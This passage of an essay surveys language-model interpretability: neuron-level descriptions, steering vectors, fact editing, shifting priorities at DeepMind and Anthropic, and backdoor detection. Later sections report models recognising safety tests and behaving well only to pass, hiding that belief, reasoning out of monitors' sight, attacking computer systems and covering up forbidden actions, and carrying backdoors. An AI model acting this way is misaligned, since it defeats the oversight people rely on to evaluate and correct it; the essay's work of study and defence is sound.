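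This average change is small, but the loss would also rise by 2.9% if it doubled on 2.9% of the tokens and stayed the same on the rest. Removing weak activations is also bound to do less harm than removing strong ones. The important question is whether neurons compare well with other units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse as the features from sparse autoencoders.

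In the experiments with images, people could predict a unit's strongest responses but not its more moderate ones. However, if a neuron has most of its effect when its activation is extreme, as Tigges and colleagues found, a description that covers only the extremes may be enough for most purposes.

Next they traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

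Finally, they had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, and then tested the descriptions in three ways.

In the detection test, a judge model read a description and decided whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the non-firing passages were random text. This baseline is easy because a random passage usually has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. A text about Denver is much easier to tell from a recipe than from a text about Salt Lake City. An accuracy of 95% can also mean many false alarms when a neuron rarely fires. If a neuron fires in one passage out of a thousand, and the judge is wrong about 5% of both firing and non-firing passages, it would pick out about 51 of the thousand, and at most one of those would be right.

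The simulation test descends from the stricter score from 2023. Switching a neuron off makes the model's predictions worse. Tigges and colleagues replaced the neuron's activations with simulated ones, in the range where it is strongly active, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The simulation repaired 73% of what could be repaired. For example, if switching the neuron off raised the loss by 0.010, and at most 0.008 of that could be repaired, the simulation would repair about 0.006. This measure is better than a correlation because it counts errors only as far as they affect the model's predictions. But it provides little information about texts on which the neuron is weakly active.

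Texts written from the descriptions activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Such texts test a description on new cases, much as a generated image tests what an image unit detects. But a neuron that responds very strongly to one text could respond just as strongly to something else.

These results are far better than those of 2023. But the model, the tools and the tests all changed in between, so the numbers don't show how much of the improvement comes from neurons being easier to understand than people had thought.

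### A smaller share of a larger number

Those sparsity measurements all came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the first one on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. The study fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token, whereas the original measurement fixed the share of neurons to remove.

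Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold. The number also rose in the other model families that don't use a mixture of experts.

| Family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
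|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The falling share supports Goodfire's claim that most neurons are unimportant at any given moment. But the absolute number matters more to someone trying to follow what the model does with one token, and it is rising, which makes the task harder.

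The study also casts doubt on the 92.2% figure. The model Goodfire tested has a shared expert, which is active for every token, and Tigges and colleagues did not apply their rule to it. If we count the shared expert, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of about 8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all of the active neurons together, the model needed 12%. That is still a small share, so the correction only weakens the claim.

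### What the critics say

The essay caused an unusually public argument. One researcher called it a major moment in scientific history, according to *Media Monitor*, which cites the MIT Technology Review article, but others were much less impressed.

Christopher Potts of Stanford, who worked on the 2023 audit, said that the idea was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. The first criticism was fair in October, but the November study supplied measurements. The second still applies, because those measurements do not remove the vagueness of ordinary language.

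Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, thinks that people understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the leading models. According to *Media Monitor*, he also wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Cammarata's 90% measures something different, the share of neurons with a recognisable function, so the two figures need not conflict. Similarly, a person can know 90% of the words in a physics paper and still not follow the argument. Hilton's number is hard to check because there is no agreed unit for the workings of a model, but he has a reasonable point that knowing what individual neurons do is only a start.

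Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the work on modular addition, found the essay interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that he thinks it uses the word "readable" too loosely.

Cammarata agrees that some people have taken his claims too far, and that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that combinations might matter in the residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer passes from layer to layer. Neurons read from this list and add to it. Linsefors expects concepts to overlap in the list, where there is much more need for compression, but not in the neurons, because overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. This would help to reconcile the new results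 with the BERT study, because the "neurons" in that study were positions in the list, while Tigges and colleagues studied layers containing the neurons that read from it and add to it.

Another objection, made in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), is that descriptions need testing on unusual text, because interpretability is most useful when a model behaves unexpectedly. The post suggests nonsense, invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and prompts designed to get round the model's safety training. It also proposes that a description should help us predict the model's behaviour better than we could from the prompt alone.

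As with neuron 221, the average can hide errors in rare cases. A description that is right for 95% of ordinary passages could be wrong for most attempts to misuse the model, and the average would hardly change, because such attempts are rare in ordinary text.

Money is also at stake. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about buying it or forming a partnership. This is a reason to value tests by people outside the company, though it is not evidence against the results. inneratom-ai plans one such test, a labelling study to check Cammarata's 90%.

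### From labelled parts to the whole

Suppose that the critics are wrong and every neuron has an accurate description. Would a person with the full list understand the model?

She would still need to know what each neuron does to the rest of the network. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. The neuron seems to respond to a strange mixture of computer security and the Bible, even though it has one simple effect.

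Shone and Dunlap found that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that the neurons involved mostly represent things related to the fact. So facts are spread out, yet people can still read the pieces. (In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they also use neurons to steer models.)

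A list with both kinds of description would be much more useful, but it would be very long. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for a single token, which is a word or part of a word. At five seconds each, reading the descriptions of those neurons would take nearly 400 hours.

Nobody would read all the descriptions, but a researcher can use a method built by Arora and colleagues to trace the few neurons that matter most for a particular answer. This selection can leave out something important, as the circuit for network A did when the permitted average error was 0.5. Mistakes in the descriptions also add up. If each description independently has a 90% chance of being right, an explanation that depends on ten of them has only a 35% chance of being right throughout.

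If a model has simple large-scale regularities, like the critical density in Bedau's traffic jam, there may be an easier way than going through its parts. Descriptions of neurons might help a researcher notice these regularities, but she would have to look for them separately.

For now, the descriptions help more with understanding why a model gave a particular answer than with understanding the whole model. Someone who finds the John neuron can partly explain why the model answered "John" and can predict that switching the neuron off should make that answer less likely in both contexts. But she may have no idea how the model will answer a question about tax law.

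### When machines write and read the descriptions

In both the OpenAI and Goodfire tests, a model writes the description and a model reads it, so a good score shows that information has passed from one machine to another. In principle, the information could pass in a way that people can't follow, for example if the simulator picked up on odd choices of words. Bills and colleagues checked for this by asking people which descriptions they preferred, and people preferred those with high scores. This offers some reassurance, but people can prefer a description without being able to predict anything from it.

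A direct test would replace the simulator with a person. She would read the description, mark the words where she expects the neuron to fire, and compare her marks with the real activations. Most descriptions are short and in plain English, so she would probably do well. Doing well would show that she understands what activates the neuron, at least in ordinary text.

It would show nothing about the hundreds of thousands of descriptions she hasn't read. By Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's account, the researcher, her agents and her catalogue might together understand a great deal about the model. How much she herself understands depends on what she can answer without the catalogue. The same problem arises when scientists rely on each other's expertise, but they can usually ask each other for their reasons. The researcher can ask an agent for its reasons too, but she then has to check those answers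 as well.

Cammarata's retrained image network would be a good place to test a person's understanding of a whole network, because he has spent months on it and says he feels he mostly understands it. An experimenter could alter photographs in ways he hasn't tried, or switch off groups of neurons, and ask him to predict the network's answers. The experimenter could then ask the same questions of someone who knows only the 1,000 classes and has never looked inside the network. The difference between their scores would measure what Cammarata has learned from the neurons.

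## Changing and diagnosing networks without a full explanation

People can change how a network behaves without being able to explain it. A developer may find that a small alteration makes a chatbot politer every time, even though she can't say why. Lenhard would count this as pragmatic understanding, and some leading AI researchers now think such understanding is a better goal than a complete explanation.

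### Pushing a model in a chosen direction

Steering means adding a vector (a list of numbers) to a network's internal state while it runs. In a language model, that state is usually the residual stream. A layer that would normally pass on the vector h instead passes on h + α × v, where v is the steering vector and α sets its strength.

One way to find v is to run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and subtract one internal state from the other. Suppose the state is a list of only three numbers, (4, 1, 0) for a cheerful prompt and (1, 1, 2) for a gloomy one. The difference is (3, 0, −2), and adding it to the state on other prompts should make the replies more cheerful. A program can also train v, adjusting it until the model gives the desired replies.

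The network also contains ready-made vectors, because each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. In November 2026 Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, published tests of whether these vectors are useful for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons in open models by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output, without training or labelled examples.

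The chosen neurons steered the models about as well as trained methods. When used to detect harmful text, they generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The steering result is better evidence of understanding than success with a trained vector would be. A training program keeps adjusting its vector until the output is right, so nobody has to know anything about the network. Someone who picks a neuron because of what it seems to do, and then finds that it does it, has answered a what-if question correctly in advance. (When a Claude agent did the picking, the person deserves less of the credit.)

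The detection result shows that steering requires little of a neuron. A neuron can steer well if it pushes the output in the right direction, regardless of what normally makes it fire. But to detect harm, it must fire on harmful text and not on other text.

### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

If control showed that someone understood a mechanism, the best place to change a behaviour should be the place that produces it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights. They first estimated where the model stores a fact, using a method called causal tracing:

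1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In their example, it gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Keep the noise, but restore the original internal state at a few neighbouring layers, and see how much of the probability returns. If it rises to 0.462, those layers have restored half of what was lost.

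Then they used an existing method called ROME, which changes the weights in one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by how much it raised that answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

Across 652 facts, tracing did not predict where editing worked. The correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, which ROME uses by default, and close to zero at most layers. The edited layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

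There may have been little variation in editing success left for tracing to predict. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from failures at that layer. But Hase and colleagues report the same pattern with other editing methods, models and measures of success, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When they tried a version of editing that closely matched the tracing procedure, tracing was related to success, but the choice of layer still predicted success much better.

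The same thing can happen in network A. Ablation shows that h2 brings the output down to 0 on (1, 1). Suppose we want the output there to be 1 instead. We can change the weight on h2 from −2 to −1, or we can change h1 to max(0, 2 × x1 + 2 × x2 − 1). Either edit works, and neither affects the other three ordinary inputs. But on (0.5, 0), where A originally gives 0.5, the edit to h2 changes nothing, while the edit to h1 lowers the output to 0.

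A successful edit doesn't show that someone has found the mechanism. Many researchers had checked their claims about where a network stores something by editing that place and watching the output change, but as Hase and colleagues point out, the edit might have worked just as well elsewhere. Knowing the mechanism can still help people foresee side effects that the usual tests miss.

Later work suggests two reasons why tracing a fact in a language model may not show where to edit it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued that an intervention can change the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. Shone and Dunlap found that models recall facts through several paths. If so, there is no single location for tracing to find, and an edit may succeed by overriding all the paths at once.

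### One vector, several effects

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on which of four strengths was used. One of the tasks was to write in a negative tone. This is a counterexample to the view that a direction in a network's internal state stands for a concept, so that a stronger push gives more of it. Many researchers think of directions this way because steering works well. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered for their own task, but whose sum steered for an unrelated one.

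Network A shows how strength can matter this much. Starting from (0, 0), adding 1 to x1 raises the output from 0 to 1, but adding 2 leaves it at 0. Someone who had tried only adding 1 might expect adding 2 to raise the output further.

Hewitt used training to find vectors with these properties, so ordinary steering vectors may behave more simply. Hewitt replies that nobody has given a good definition of a "natural" vector that would exclude these. Even if someone does, success at one strength is weak evidence about what a vector represents, so researchers have to test the other strengths.

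A feature's description also may not reveal whether changing that feature will change the model's answer. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic collected ten groups of features with similar descriptions, although only one feature in each group steered the model's answer to a particular question. For "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features looked as if they might represent blue. The researchers could tell them apart only by examining them more closely, for example by checking what each one influenced later in the network.

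### Why a test gave the wrong result

Partial understanding has been most useful for diagnosis. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved as intended, and the rate of bad behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers made a steering vector for this recognition from a single pair of prompts. When they subtracted it, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%.

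By Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's standard, the model's recognition of the tests explains why the rate was 0% rather than higher. The researchers could find this out while knowing very little about how Sonnet 4.5 works as a whole.

However, the push might have had side effects. A strong enough push could make a model behave worse whether or not it thinks it is in a test, and the DeepMind team calls ruling this out a core difficulty. One check is to push equally hard in random directions. If the behaviour gets just as bad, the experiment provides no evidence about recognising tests.

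Researchers can also start a diagnosis from a text description of a model's internal state. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together, one to describe an internal state in text and the other to rebuild the state from that text. Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

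The training rewards accurate rebuilding rather than true descriptions, so the text can be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of the internal state led to a particular description. This is a good reason not to treat the text as an explanation, but the text can still suggest what to test next.

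### Why two leading teams changed their aims

The DeepMind team used the Sonnet 4.5 case as its main example when it announced new aims in December 2025. It had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It would choose problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and measure its progress on concrete tasks, such as predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. It would also try the simplest methods first, including reading the reasoning a model writes out.

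One reason was that models had become more interesting to study, because they now did things like recognising when they were being tested. Another was disappointment that most existing methods struggled with large models that reason at length and use tools, and that complete reverse-engineering still seemed far off. Ablation can also make an important part of a network look unimportant, because other parts may compensate when researchers remove it.

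Much of the disappointment was with sparse autoencoders, which the team worked on for much of 2024. The team judged them mainly by how accurately they rebuilt a network's activations while using few features at a time. The accuracy improved, but nobody knew how much accuracy was enough or what an improvement meant for understanding the network.

The team learned more from testing predictions. It had expected classifiers built from a few readable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Results were also poor when researchers used autoencoders to make models forget things. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, autoencoders did no better than the vector from two prompts. Autoencoders were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs that a model represents which people or places it knows facts about.

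The DeepMind team calls reverse-engineering one bet among several and can't rule out that it will work with more time and investment. The team doesn't claim that the approach is useless or that everyone should stop pursuing it.

A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into readable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had turned to work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at different levels of abstraction.

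Lindsey gives several reasons why this work is urgent. Developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" when they did so.

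These questions are about why a particular event occurred. In Parker's terms, the Anthropic team is giving more attention to understanding-why and less to understanding the whole system. A team can explain one incident without being able to answer many questions about the next.

### The case for complete explanations

Cammarata thinks the prospects for explaining networks are far better than he had feared. He argues that researchers who turned to sparse autoencoders usually ignored the original network. If the original network's neurons are readable, people can follow data through its real circuits and have AI agents run many experiments to test their explanations. The failures of sparse autoencoders would then show little about whether networks can be explained, because sparse autoencoders copy the network imperfectly.

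This is a reasonable reply to the negative results, but it doesn't address all of the DeepMind team's concerns. Even if every neuron has a clear function, a model that works for hours, uses tools and reads its own earlier output will be hard to follow, and self-repair will still make ablations misleading.

A commenter on the DeepMind post defends the search for deep explanations, arguing that important discoveries tend to come from open-ended curiosity and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Both may be right, since a field can have people doing each kind of work.

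*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more specifically that if researchers judge every method by its results on tasks, they will keep the methods that improve those results, whether or not the methods produce understanding. Hase's experiment supports this worry, because ROME edits facts very well without showing where they are stored.

The DeepMind team answers that tasks can test understanding too. In one, researchers train a model to pursue a hidden goal that others have to discover. Another is to predict the result of an intervention before trying it, which means answering a what-if question. So the objection applies to some tasks much more than to others.

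Understanding how an intervention works can also help improve it. In 2026 GPT-6 Astra rewrote some of the weights of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and made it significantly better at mathematics. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the edit was a form of steering, although many people had taken it for a new way of programming networks. The small model tended to get stuck repeating itself, so Astra had built a direction from short examples with and without repetition. The edit pushes the model's state along this direction, with a strength that depends on the current state. After recognising this, Wang and colleagues trained the part that sets the strength and improved the results further.

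They explained the edit but not how the small model does mathematics. This supports looking for explanations, but it doesn't show that an explanation must be complete to be useful.

### Conditions nobody has tested

A developer who partly understands a model can often find out why a test gave an odd result, or whether steering the model a certain way makes a known behaviour rarer. She can also estimate how often the steered model fails without knowing how the steering works. Suppose it behaves well in 3,000 cases drawn at random from ordinary use. If its failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. She can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.1%, but only for cases like the ones she sampled.

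The field originally aimed to do more. testingthewaters quotes an early paper whose authors hoped to identify new safety problems, and perhaps to anticipate problems in powerful models that didn't exist yet.

Backdoors show why this is difficult. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so a model can pass any number of ordinary tests and still have one. Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models, the largest with 8 billion weights. They steered along a direction built from six questions that Anthropic had used in earlier work on detecting backdoored models. This worked no better than steering in random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user worried about a backdoor doesn't know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice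 tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

Someone may find a better direction, but without the trigger, a user couldn't check that it had worked. A correct explanation of the whole network would help because it also covers inputs that nobody has tried, as the formulas for network A give its output on (2, 0). The user would still have to think of the right question, and, as with Rule 110, finding the answer might take as long as running the system. In a 2025 interview, quoted in a post on the website Tildes, Nanda said he saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want. Robert Wiblin, introducing the interview, wrote that Nanda's most ambitious vision for the field was "probably dead".

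A person may not need to explain the whole network to find a backdoor. Shone and Dunlap took models that had received further training, some of which had backdoors, and compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original version. Comparing the weights helped identify the neurons behind the hidden behaviour. An investigator can do this without having seen the trigger, as long as she has a trusted copy of the original model.
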